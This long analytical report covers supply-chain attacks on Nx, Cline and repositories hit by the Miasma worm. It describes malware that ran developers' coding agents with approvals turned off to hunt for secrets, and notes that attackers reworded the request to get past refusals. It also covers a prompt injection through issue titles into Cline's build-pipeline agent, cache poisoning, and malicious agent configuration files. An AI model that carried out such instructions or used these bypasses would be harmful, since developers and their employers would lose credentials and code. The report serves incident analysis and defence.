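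A coding agent may have contributed to the break-in without any attacker's influence. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) estimates that Claude Code wrote the flawed job, which a contributor submitted on August 21.

The first malicious version appeared on npm at 22:32 UTC on August 26, and the attacker released seven more versions of the main package in just over two hours. A user reported the problem at 00:30. The attacker published the last two versions seven minutes later, and npm removed them all at 02:44. Kurmi gives a longer window of five hours and 20 minutes, ending when Nx revoked the compromised account's access.

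The malicious Nx releases lacked the signed record of origin that genuine releases carried. The Nx team learned from this that the packages had come from outside its pipeline, but the missing record did not stop anyone from installing them, because npm lets people install packages without one.

Some victims did not choose to install the malicious package. Opening a code editor with the Nx Console extension that night could be enough to run it, because the extension looked up the newest version of Nx when it started, and in doing so downloaded and ran the package. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that the malware often arrived this way and that it also ran in some build pipelines.

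### What the malware collected and where it sent it

The malware ran as soon as the package was installed, on macOS and Linux but not on Windows. It copied the environment variables, took the developer's login token from GitHub's command-line program and looked for an npm publishing token. It also changed the developer's terminal settings so that each new terminal window tried to shut the computer down. Google tracks this malware as QUIETVAULT.

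The malware then checked for three agents that run in a terminal, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It turned off approval prompts when it started any it found, and asked for a list of files likely to contain secrets. The malware itself read the listed files and added their contents to the stolen data. The attacker did not need prompt injection, because the malware could give the agent instructions as the developer would. Kurmi describes this as the first known supply chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) to use developers' own AI assistants.

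The malware used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded all the data there. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attacker wanted to avoid running a server, which investigators could have traced. The attacker had used a free web service for the earlier theft of Nx's npm token, but it stores only 100 records for anonymous users, far too few for this many victims. An upload to GitHub may also have attracted less attention on a developer's machine than a connection to an unfamiliar address.

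The attacker had encoded the files in a way that was easy to reverse, so anyone who found the repository could read the victims' secrets. On machines where the malware could not get a GitHub token, it gathered secrets and saved them to the disk but could not send them. Wiz does not know how many people were in this position.

GitHub disabled the repositories at about 09:00 UTC on August 27. Wiz estimated that the data had been public for around eight hours, which was long enough for the attacker and others to copy it. New repositories kept appearing that day because the malicious package was still on some machines.

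### Two counts of the damage

Wiz collected the leaked data for more than a thousand of the victims. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, made its own count from its records of GitHub activity. In the second stage in the table, which began on August 28, the attackers used the stolen tokens to make private repositories public.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
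|---|---|---|
| First stage: exposure | over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| First stage: distinct secrets | over 2,000, "verified" | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Victims with an AI agent installed | about 50% | 33% |
| Second stage: private repositories made public | over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Second stage: secrets in those repositories | thousands of valid credentials | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

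The first-stage counts are fairly close. GitGuardian found 1,346 repositories with the attacker's naming pattern in all, but its count includes only those in which it detected a secret, during about 15 hours on August 27. The number of secrets is harder to compare. If Wiz's "verified" means the credentials worked when tested, Wiz found nearly twice as many working credentials as GitGuardian.

GitGuardian's and Wiz's counts differ more for the second stage, and neither company explains why. GitGuardian worked from GitHub's public log, which records an event each time a repository becomes public, so its total may include repositories that were visible only briefly. Wiz gives its figure as a minimum. By either count, the second stage exposed several times as many repositories as the first, and these held companies' private code instead of a single file of stolen data. GitGuardian found at least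 one secret in 2,399 of the repositories it counted, about 22%.

Wiz also counted more than 20,000 files that the malware had taken from 225 users with the help of their agents. Despite their number, these files were probably the least serious part of the theft.

### How little the agents added

The agent search failed at several points. About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had at least one of the three agents. Most of those had Claude Code, while roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini CLI and 5% had Amazon Q. Some of these agents could not run because the account had no credit or the login did not work. In other cases, Claude Code required approval before it would run in a mode that skips approvals.

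The agents that did run often refused. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Amazon Q, which used Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its default settings confined it to the project folder, which made almost a quarter of its searches fail. That restriction did not depend on the model recognizing anything suspicious. In many other cases, agents from all three products searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

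The attacker rewrote the request at least twice during the attack. One version presented the search as an authorized security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

Wiz concludes that the AI search stole data in under a quarter of cases overall. That figure seems to refer to its whole sample, since it found files from 250 infections among more than a thousand. GitGuardian reports a similar share, 26%, but only of the machines on which the malware had tried to use an agent. The agent produced the list of files on 95 of those 366 machines, equal to about 9% of all 1,079 repositories in GitGuardian's count. The two companies therefore disagree on how often the agents carried out the malware's instructions, though both found that most attempts failed.

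The 20,000 files contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the malware's ordinary code had collected more than a thousand working GitHub tokens. Most of the secrets from the agents' files were keys for AI services and for cloud platforms such as AWS and Azure. A single cloud key can be worth more to an attacker than a hundred others, so the small number does not prove that the search was harmless. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the request targeted digital wallets.

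Developers' tools keep their tokens in predictable places, so a short fixed script could collect the most valuable credentials on nearly every machine. An agent's flexibility would help mainly with secrets in unusual places. Wiz adds that using AI may help malware avoid detection but makes it less consistent.

The software security company Socket, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), is more worried, warning that any tool able to start an AI assistant "inherits" the assistant's reach. In the Nx attack, the assistant could reach little that the malware could not already. The warning would matter more for an agent with a live connection to something the malware could not open by itself, such as a company database or chat system.

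These results also date from August 2025. JetBrains' figures for mid-2026 suggest that the same malware would now find an agent on far more developers' machines. It is less clear whether those agents would do more for it, because current models may refuse more of its requests.

### Stolen tokens that kept working

GitHub's takedown removed the public copies of the tokens but did not revoke the tokens themselves. On the morning of August 28 (UTC), more than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's data still worked, and on the evening of August 29 almost 80% did. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk before the evening of August 30, after which about 5% were still valid.

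The attackers used the gap, and by the evening of August 28 they were renaming victims' private repositories and making them public. According to Wiz, they did this through at least 480 compromised accounts, about two thirds of which belonged to organizations. One organization had more than 700 repositories exposed. Kurmi reports that the attackers also copied organizations' repositories into the compromised users' accounts, so a company's code might still be public after the company made its own repository private again. In a third stage, beginning on August 31, attackers used two users' accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to one organization.

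One developer's token could expose so much because of the permissions it carried. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that the "repo" permission grants full access to public and private repositories, and its *Authorizing OAuth apps* adds that OAuth apps cannot be limited to read-only access to source code. A developer at the web shop who logged in to fix a single project could therefore have left a token on the laptop that opened every private repository the developer could use, including the employer's. The attackers could have exposed only one project if the token had been limited to it. If the token had lacked permission to change a repository's visibility, they could still have copied the code but not published it in the company's name.

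GitHub's bulk revocation reduced the share of working tokens far more in one day than the victims had in the previous two and a half days. Many victims did not know they had anything to revoke. The malware had created the repositories in developers' personal accounts, where their employers' security teams had no logs. Nx posted warnings in the repositories, but the news often did not reach the right people at the affected companies. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations directly, and the vast majority said they had not previously heard about the attack's effect on them. GitGuardian sent 482 warning emails to developers.

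GitHub could revoke only its own tokens. When Wiz published its analysis, almost 100 of the leaked npm tokens, more than 40%, still worked. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud began to infect npm packages. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) reports that the program's operator used npm tokens from the Nx leak, and Wiz considers the outbreak "directly downstream" of the Nx attack in its own *Shai-Hulud* (2025). Revocation was also slow after a second Shai-Hulud outbreak in November. Wiz found that more than 60% of the npm tokens leaked in that outbreak still worked on December 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025).

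### From one developer's token to the cloud

For most victims, the public record ends with leaked tokens and exposed code, but Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) follows one case much further. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated a break-in at an unnamed company. Google calls the intruder UNC6426 ("UNC" stands for "uncategorized") and distinguishes it from the unknown group that tampered with Nx. Google does not explain how UNC6426 obtained the company's token, but the malware had put it in a public repository, so UNC6426 may have had no connection to the people who stole it.

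The attack reached the company when an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension. The extension triggered an update, and the malicious package ran its installation script with the employee's permissions. Google recommends using package managers that do not run such scripts, or sandboxing the developer's tools. The malware would not have started if the package had lacked permission to run code during installation. If it had run without access to the employee's credentials, it would have had no GitHub token to steal or use for uploads.

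The malware took the employee's personal access token, a credential that lets programs act on GitHub as that user. Later the same day, the unknown group used it to make its first requests to the company's GitHub environment. The token gave access to much more than the employee's own projects. Google argues that restricting the token to specific repositories would have limited the intruder's next move, but does not claim that this would have ended the attack. That caution seems right, because one repository with a useful build pipeline might have been enough to continue. A token that expired within a day would have been more effective against UNC6426, which began to explore the company's GitHub environment two days after the infection.

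UNC6426 used a publicly available tool that extracts secrets by running malicious jobs in a company's build pipeline. With it, the intruder obtained the credentials of a service account, which is an account for an automated process instead of a person. This worked because the stolen token let the intruder add a job and the pipeline gave secrets to that job. If the token had not allowed the intruder to add or change jobs, or if only reviewed jobs could receive secrets, the intruder probably could not have gone beyond the source code. Even then, the company would not have been entirely safe, because Wiz and GitGuardian found many working credentials in other companies' private repositories.

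Three days after the infection, UNC6426 used the service account to enter the company's production environment at AWS. The company's pipeline could log in to AWS without a permanent key by using a standard called OpenID Connect. GitHub confirmed the identity of a pipeline job, and AWS gave the job temporary credentials for a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

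This arrangement is normally safer than a stored key because temporary credentials soon expire. But an intruder who controls the pipeline can request new ones. AWS granted the request because it came through a channel that the company had configured AWS to trust. Limiting that trust to a particular repository and a reviewed release job might have blocked the request. Nx adopted the same standard for publishing to npm after its own token was stolen, but it also requires a person to confirm each release with a second login factor, so an intruder who controlled only a pipeline job could not publish a release.

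The role that UNC6426 had entered was meant for deploying software, but it could also create new roles and attach permissions to them. UNC6426 used it to create a role with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the malware stole the employee's token.

Google calls the deployment role "overly permissive." The clearest example is its permission to create administrators, which a role that only updates existing infrastructure does not need. Google suggests removing that permission or granting it only for a limited time with a second person's approval, and says that the intruder's path would then have been "significantly delayed or blocked entirely." The intruder would still have had the role's other permissions in the production account, which may have been enough to do some damage.

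**Theft and destruction.** With administrator access, UNC6426 opened and copied files from the company's cloud storage and decrypted application keys. It shut down and deleted production servers and databases. It also renamed all of the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The cloud destruction, which UNC6426 carried out by hand, was similar to what the attacker behind the Amazon Q release had asked for.

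Google says that a perimeter that let only approved networks and identities reach the production systems would have blocked both the copying and the deletions, even with stolen credentials. This is probably too confident, because an administrator can often change the account's rules, so someone outside the account would have to control the perimeter. Google also sells a product of this kind, although the victim's systems were on AWS.

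The company detected the activity three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruder's access, but the deletions had already happened. Google does not report whether the company recovered its databases or how much the theft cost. It identifies two earlier chances to notice, first when the employee's token appeared in a public repository and then when an account that existed to deploy software created an administrator.

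Google has withheld the exact dates, but the malicious packages were on npm only during the night of August 26–27. UNC6426 therefore probably began exploring the company's GitHub environment on August 28 or 29, when most of the leaked tokens still worked, and entered AWS on August 29 or 30. GitHub revoked the leaked tokens in bulk at about the same time. By then, canceling the employee's token might not have been enough, because UNC6426 had a second set of credentials from the pipeline. Revoking the token on the first day would have left the group without a working credential.

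### Whether an agent stole the token

Google and Wiz agree on most of this case, but each has published conflicting accounts of what the coding agent did. According to Wiz's detailed analysis, the malware extracted the GitHub and npm tokens directly and used agents to identify additional files. Wiz's later, much shorter entry on UNC6426 says instead that the malware harvested credentials, including GitHub tokens, "by leveraging" an AI tool on the machine.

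Google's publications also differ on the AI's role in the theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) says the agents searched for other secrets "in addition to these tokens," which matches Wiz's detailed analysis. The main text of the Google Cloud report says only that the malware used the AI tool to "attempt" a search. But a diagram in the same report says the malware obtained the employee's keys with help from AI, which identified files of interest, and the summary at the front says language models automated the theft of credentials. The Hacker News repeated the stronger version. Google's own digest of the report, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Mechler and Lister, 2026), does not mention AI in its account of this case and presents it as a lesson in limiting pipeline privileges.

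The malware's code shows that the more modest version is correct. Analyses by Kurmi and Snyk show that an ordinary routine requests the token from GitHub's command-line program without using a model. Wiz's figures also support this version. All of the more than 1,700 users in its count lost a GitHub token, because the malware needed one to create the public repository, but only about half of the victims in its sample had an agent installed.

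In Google's account, the later steps did not involve a coding agent either. UNC6426 used stolen credentials and existing tools to move from GitHub to AWS, and the permissions on those credentials determined how far it could go. An attacker who had compromised the employee's coding agent and made it send out the same token could have followed the same path.

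## Cline, February 2026: an issue-sorting agent and an unauthorised release

On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. The release also installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers without their asking for it. The attacker probably got in through an AI agent that Cline used in its build pipeline to sort issues, whereas the attackers behind the Nx releases had obtained their npm token through an ordinary bug in a pipeline job. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no permission to change the code, but an outsider who compromised it could still gain the right to publish Cline's software.

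### An agent that any GitHub user could reach

Cline added the issue-sorting workflow on December 21, 2025. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the workflow started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue on the project's GitHub page, and Claude could run commands on the runner while analyzing the issue. *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan's account of how he found the weakness, adds that Claude could also edit files and fetch web pages.

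The issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could attempt a prompt injection by opening an issue. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command every time, though he does not say how many times he tried. Cline later said the setup was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands in its pipeline.

The workflow's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but could not push changes, and the runner lasted for only one job. The only secret the workflow could access directly was a key for Anthropic's models. Someone checking those permissions might have concluded that an attacker could do no worse than run up a large bill for AI use and vandalize some issues.

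### Why the read-only limit failed

Those permissions did not cover the build cache. A pipeline needs the same third-party packages on almost every run, so GitHub lets a job save them in a cache for later jobs to reuse. At the time, any workflow running on a project's main branch could write to that branch's cache, even if its own work did not use caching. The issue-sorting workflow therefore shared a cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly workflow held tokens for publishing to npm and to two editor extension marketplaces, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX.

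An intruder who could run commands in the issue-sorting job could replace the cached packages with altered ones. The nightly workflow would then load them and run the intruder's code in a job that had access to the publishing tokens, which is lateral movement within a single pipeline. The read-only token protected the source code but not the cache, and the nightly job ran code from both.

GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the issue-sorting job had no permission to delete one. Khan found that an intruder could still cause GitHub to discard the genuine entries. This became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began discarding old entries immediately instead of once a day.

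Cline's workflow for official releases did not use the cache, but the nightly tokens could publish official releases too. The extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and npm can tie one to a package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for its nightly and official versions. Cline required a maintainer to approve official releases, but someone with a stolen token could bypass that step by uploading a package directly to the registry.

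The general danger was public knowledge by then. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), Khan described building a tool to find risky workflows. He at first treated jobs with read-only access and no secrets as false alarms, but changed his mind because of the cache. Documentation for GitHub's code scanner also describes how an unprivileged workflow can use the cache to run code in a privileged one.

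### A report that went unanswered

Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to a developer at Cline by email on January 8, sent a message to the chief executive on January 18 and emailed the security address again on February 7. The only response was a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. Cline later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

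Someone else had already tried the attack. Michael Bargury, the Zenity co-founder who had commented on the Amazon Q case, reconstructed the events from public GitHub archives in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Khan had run his tests on a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could see his test issues from January 2. On January 26, an unknown account began testing similar techniques. On January 28 (UTC), the account opened an issue in Cline's real repository that copied Khan's method, then closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error."

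Khan says the account was not his and that he tested only on the copy. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log of Bargury's investigation, supports his denial, because his tests and those from the unknown account sent data to different web addresses.

Khan's public tests probably prompted the January 28 attempt, which came 12 days before he published his article and so cannot have been a response to it. But if Cline had acted on the first report, it would have had almost four weeks to remove the workflow before anyone attacked it.

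### The wrong token

An intruder might already have taken credentials before Cline removed the workflow, so Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens on February 9. It replaced the two marketplace tokens, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

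The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked, and Khan forwarded the information to the company. On February 11, Cline replied that it had fully rotated its credentials, that every earlier token was invalid, and that it had audited its releases and users did not need to do anything. Six days later, the person with the npm token used it. Cline then wrote to Khan that he had been right and that it should have looked into his warning more carefully.

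Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists a second rotation on February 11, but Cline's post-mortem describes only the one on February 9. In either case, a management page was poor evidence that the token had stopped working, and Cline could have checked by trying to use the token.

Unlike many victims of the Nx attack, Cline knew its tokens might have been stolen, and it believed it had revoked them. An overlooked credential led to a more harmful release in October 2026. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used an unrevoked key for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models, to steal GitHub tokens. They then published a package on PyPI, the main Python registry, that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

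### Who took the token, and how

Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have taken the npm token but cites no records showing the theft. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method.

Fairly strong circumstantial evidence suggests that the intruder came in through the issue-sorting agent. The unknown account attacked that agent on January 28 and opened more test issues over the next few days. Between January 31 and February 3, the nightly release workflow failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognized as a sign of a cache-tampering tool he had published. He was at first unsure whether the intruder had used the issue-sorting agent. In a later update, quoted in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, he said that a different actor had found his test and used it to obtain Cline's credentials.

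Bargury also concludes with "high confidence" that the same account published the release on February 17, but his evidence for this is much weaker. The release came twenty days after the attack on the agent, and he cites nothing that connects the account to the upload. Whoever stole the token could have passed it to somebody else. The anonymous email adds to the uncertainty, since its sender may have been the thief, the publisher, both or neither.

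Other accounts don't clearly separate the theft of the token from its later use. The Hacker News (2026) writes that the culprit is unknown but also that Khan's scenario is "exactly what happened." Snyk writes that the actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow by then. If the token was stolen through that workflow, the theft must have happened earlier.

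The motive is also unknown. Bargury thinks the release was probably a security researcher's demonstration, partly because it contained no malware. The same account had probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for people who look for security flaws. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs thought the release looked more like a prank. Both explanations fit what the release did, but a researcher could have demonstrated the flaw by showing Cline the token, without installing anything on strangers' computers.

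No one has explained the choice of OpenClaw either. A reader of LWN (2026) asked why someone who could install any program, including one for controlling the machine remotely, would choose this one. One possible reason is security researcher Yuval Zacharia's argument, quoted in Snyk's article, that an attacker who can send instructions to an agent on somebody's machine does not need custom malware. However, none of the published analyses found that the person behind this release could send such instructions.

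### What could have reached users

Khan warned that an attacker could publish malware to "millions of developers" through Cline's extension for code editors. The company had recently celebrated 5 million installs of the extension. Many editors update extensions automatically, so a malicious update could have read source code and login keys without the developer doing anything further. Snyk describes this figure as more than 5 million users, but installs can overcount users because one person can install an extension several times and others stop using it. Even a fraction of 5 million developers would have far outnumbered the known victims of the Nx attack.

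Cline reduced the possible harm before the unauthorized release by replacing the marketplace tokens on February 9. The rotation was only partly successful, but the remaining token could publish only the command-line program, so most of Cline's users were protected. That program had about 90,000 downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, whose report appears in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

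The remaining token was still dangerous. The unauthorized release ran a script when someone installed it, as the malicious Nx packages had. SafeDep points out that the same script could have installed a program that steals credentials or given the attacker remote control of the machine.

### What the release did

The unauthorized version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Cline found that 2.3.0 differed from the previous version only in its version number and installation script. The script installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, open files and browse the web.

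Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the release was. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), Sai Likhith of StepSecurity called OpenClaw a particularly dangerous choice because it runs a permanent background service with broad access to the machine. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, rated the impact as low because the release neither set up nor started that service. Plate's assessment fits the evidence better, because Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running, and this release only installed it. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script fetched the newest version, which by mid-February presumably included the fix.

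The companies also gave different advice about credentials. Plate wrote that users did not need to replace them, while Snyk recommended replacing any accessible on an affected machine. Nothing in the release copied credentials, so Snyk's advice was a precaution.

The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Bargury objected that a breach of this kind was "as high as it gets." The rating suits the contents of the package but barely reflects how much access the intruder had.

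Reports that the release affected about 4,000 machines can be traced to Likhith, who wrote that it had been downloaded approximately 4,000 times. The Hacker News also calls the number a count of downloads, and credits it to StepSecurity. An article excerpted by LWN gives the number just after saying that every developer who installed or updated Cline during those hours received OpenClaw, so a reader could easily take it for a count of developers.

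The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many machines installed a package. A build pipeline may download the same package on every run, and security companies' scanners download new releases to inspect them. A company can also download a package once and distribute it internally to many computers. Plate reports 418,545 downloads of all versions over the 30 days to February 17, or about 4,650 every eight hours on average. The 4,000 downloads therefore look like normal traffic, an unknown share of which is automated. The number of machines was probably lower, but neither Cline nor StepSecurity gives a figure.

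The Hacker News quotes Microsoft's security researchers as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is some independent evidence that the script worked.

### Cline's audit of its other releases

After the incident, Cline checked everything it had published between December 21 and February 17. It matched every version of its VS Code extension, including the nightly ones, to an authorized run of its release pipeline. It compared its npm packages with the source code file by file. It also checked the changes to its main source code and reviewed its plugin for JetBrains editors, which has a separate repository and credentials. The company found no other unauthorized release and said nobody had accessed users' data.

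The npm comparison is strong evidence because it would have revealed altered files. The check on the VS Code extension is weaker because it matched releases to pipeline runs. An attacker who tampered with the cache could have changed a nightly version during an authorized run, and that version would still have matched Cline's records. The post-mortem does not describe a file-by-file comparison for the extension. There is no sign that anyone received an altered version, but the check could not rule it out.

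### What Cline and GitHub changed

Cline removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and said any future automation would be read-only and unable to run commands. It stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. The company also promised a formal process, with deadlines, for handling security reports, and hired outside firms to audit its pipeline.

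Cline now publishes to npm only through OpenID Connect, the standard that Nx also adopted. Plate and Likhith both found that Cline had already published genuine releases this way. It had apparently left token-based publishing enabled as well, so the stolen token still worked. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting token-based publishing once a project has set up OpenID Connect.

Like the malicious Nx packages, the unauthorized release had no signed record of origin. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release for this after 14 minutes, but npm continued to offer it for almost eight hours. Requiring a signed record would have blocked this upload, but not a malicious version built by Cline's own nightly workflow from a tampered cache. Such a version could have carried a valid signature, as malicious packages did in the Miasma attack that June. Removing the cache from the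 release workflows prevented that second kind of attack.

GitHub has since closed the cache route more generally. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026), announced in June, lets workflows that outsiders can trigger read the main branch's cache but not write to it. If this rule had applied in January, an intruder could still have hijacked Cline's agent and taken its Anthropic key, but could not have used the cache to reach the publishing tokens. Another GitHub change in June freezes important npm accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. That would not have helped Cline, because the intruder already had a valid token.

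Preventing an agent from running commands may not be enough either. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes workflows in which the model only labels or summarizes issues, but a later step inserts its answer into a script. An attacker who can influence the answer may be able to run commands through that script. The examples include a workflow that Google published for others to copy. Agents that review pull requests can be attacked through configuration files in proposed changes, which they can treat as instructions from the project's owner before anyone has approved them. *GitInject* tested eleven attacks on agents from four providers and identified these files as the central problem.

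## Miasma, June 2026: a worm in coding agents' configuration files

In June 2026, malware called Miasma put malicious configuration files for coding agents into at least 123 GitHub repositories, two of them Microsoft's. Miasma is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It used stolen tokens to add itself to victims' packages and repositories, where other developers would run it. The earlier Nx malware had stolen tokens from individual machines and left people to use them later.

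### How one theft leads to the next

The cycle begins with a stolen credential with write access to a repository. The worm uses it to add a program that steals credentials, along with settings that make developers' tools start that program when someone opens the project. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) explains that downloading an infected repository is safe but opening it is dangerous. When another developer opens one, the program collects the credentials on that machine, and the worm can then infect any other repositories those credentials give it write access to.

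The worm needs write access to spread. A thief with a read-only token for the web shop's repository could copy the code and any passwords in it, but could not alter what the shop's developers download. With write access, the thief can reach everyone who later opens the project, and those people have tokens of their own. Suppose each stolen token can change five repositories, and each repository exposes one more developer with a similar token. The first theft leads to five more, and those lead to 25. Real growth would be slower because developers share projects, but the number of victims can keep rising as long as each theft leads to more than one other.

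On June 3, the worm took 49 seconds to make the same malicious change to five repositories belonging to one maintainer. The best known was mantine-datatable, which displays tables on web pages. SafeDep at first thought the worm had stolen the maintainer's token seconds earlier, because a new repository for stolen data had appeared just before the first change. GitHub's logs, described in SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, later showed that the token dated from January 17. Attackers had most likely stolen it in an earlier attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries.

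The maintainer had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May. The January token still worked because GitHub can keep several tokens active under one authorization for an app, and he had not revoked that authorization. His password and second login factor did not help, since a token works without them.

### From Shai-Hulud to Miasma

Miasma descends from Shai-Hulud, the npm worm that followed the Nx leak in September 2025. According to Xygeni's *New Threats in Open Source*, that worm republished itself in about 700 package versions during its first outbreak. In 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP used a newer version, Mini Shai-Hulud, against TanStack and other projects.

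The wider campaign also reached GitHub. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) summarizes a US government advisory about a malicious version of Nx Console, the editor extension that had helped spread the Nx malware the year before. The advisory also covers the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

TeamPCP published Mini Shai-Hulud's code on May 12. Miasma appeared less than three weeks later.

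| Date in 2026 | Where the malicious code appeared | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Red Hat packages on npm | 32 packages, over 90 versions |
| June 3 | Other npm packages | 57 packages, at least 286 versions |
| June 3–5 | Source repositories on GitHub | at least 123 repositories |
| Early June | PyPI packages | 18 packages, 23 versions |
| Late June | LeoPlatform packages on npm | 23 packages |

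The worm infected the 57 packages in this wave in less than two hours. StepSecurity (2026) found that more than 50 of them belonged to a single maintainer. The worm also infected source repositories, and SafeDep attributes the infection of that maintainer's packages and repositories to one stolen token. The most popular package in the wave, a kit for the voice service Vapi, had more than 408,000 downloads a month.

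The PyPI figures come from The Hacker News' *Microsoft Restores Some GitHub Repos* (2026), which reports 23 packages but lists 18 names, five of them with two malicious versions each. Some of the packages were genuine tools for biological research, and others imitated the names of popular packages. Phoenix Security's *Miasma/Hades Variant Hits LeoPlatform* describes the late June wave, in which an attacker republished every package under one maintainer's account. By the time researchers wrote about the wave, 338 GitHub repositories held credentials uploaded from infected machines.

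### Genuine signatures on malicious packages

The attacker reached Red Hat's packages through an employee's GitHub account. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* reports that a stolen session cookie, which keeps a browser logged in, had been on underground markets for seven weeks before the attack. The attacker used the account to add steps to Red Hat's build pipeline, which then published the malicious packages. The pipeline published them through OpenID Connect, so the attacker did not need a permanent publishing token.

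The packages carried authentic provenance signatures because Red Hat's own pipeline had published them. A provenance signature, which the malicious Nx and Cline releases lacked, is a signed record of a package's origin. It proves which pipeline produced the package and lets anyone check that the package has not changed since. It does not prove that the pipeline ran only the steps its owners intended. The security company Endor Labs, quoted by VentureBeat, likewise says that such a record "does not prove the build was authorized."

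Microsoft, which analyzed the Red Hat attack, describes the signatures on the worm's later copies as forged, but a careful check would not have exposed them. Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* (2026) found that the signature in the TanStack attack was legitimate and had been issued to the victim's own pipeline, so a registry that checked it would have had no reason to reject the package.

Red Hat therefore needed a control earlier in the process. According to Cloudsmith, a security company quoted in *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* (Paganini, 2026), nobody had reviewed the attacker's changes. If the pipeline had published only reviewed code, the attacker probably could not have published those changes with the employee's account alone.

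The 32 packages together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) identifies them as parts of the company's web console for cloud customers. Red Hat released no new version of the console during the attack, and its publishing process removes installation scripts. The company removed the malicious packages from npm and told customers that, on the evidence so far, they did not need to do anything. That advice concerned Red Hat's own products, and developers who installed the packages from npm could still have lost credentials. Microsoft advised them to replace any credentials the malware might have reached.

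Microsoft found that the malware looked for credentials for GitHub, npm and the three largest cloud services, as well as login keys for other machines. It could also plant a decoy token and delete the user's home directory if someone revoked that token. A victim who followed the usual advice to revoke every suspicious token might therefore have lost files.

GitHub canceled all npm tokens that could publish without a second login factor, a much broader step than its response to the Nx attack. This removed one way for the worm to spread but could not prevent it from publishing through a hijacked pipeline.

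### Backdoors in configuration files

Configuration files are a convenient place for a backdoor because developers expect them in a repository and seldom read them closely. SafeDep says most review processes ignore the folders that hold agents' settings. In one Microsoft repository, the attacker described the malicious change as an edit to the program, although it altered no source code. The attacker also backdated the change to 2020 so that it looked like part of the project's history.

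Such a backdoor can also survive the usual clean-up, because uninstalling a malicious package removes its files but leaves the worm's settings in each developer's copy of the project, where they can start the malware again at the next session. The published npm packages for mantine-datatable stayed clean, so a developer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

SafeDep published its list of 123 infected repositories on June 5 and checked them again on June 11. The malware was still in 86 of them, or 70%. Owners had cleaned 21, including both of Microsoft's, and the other 16 were no longer public. A new search found more infected repositories, bringing the number still infected back to 123, across 56 accounts. These repositories included a bank's corporate website, a cryptocurrency exchange's code and student projects at the University of Chile. GitHub's code search covers only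 each repository's default branch, so SafeDep considers both totals minimums.

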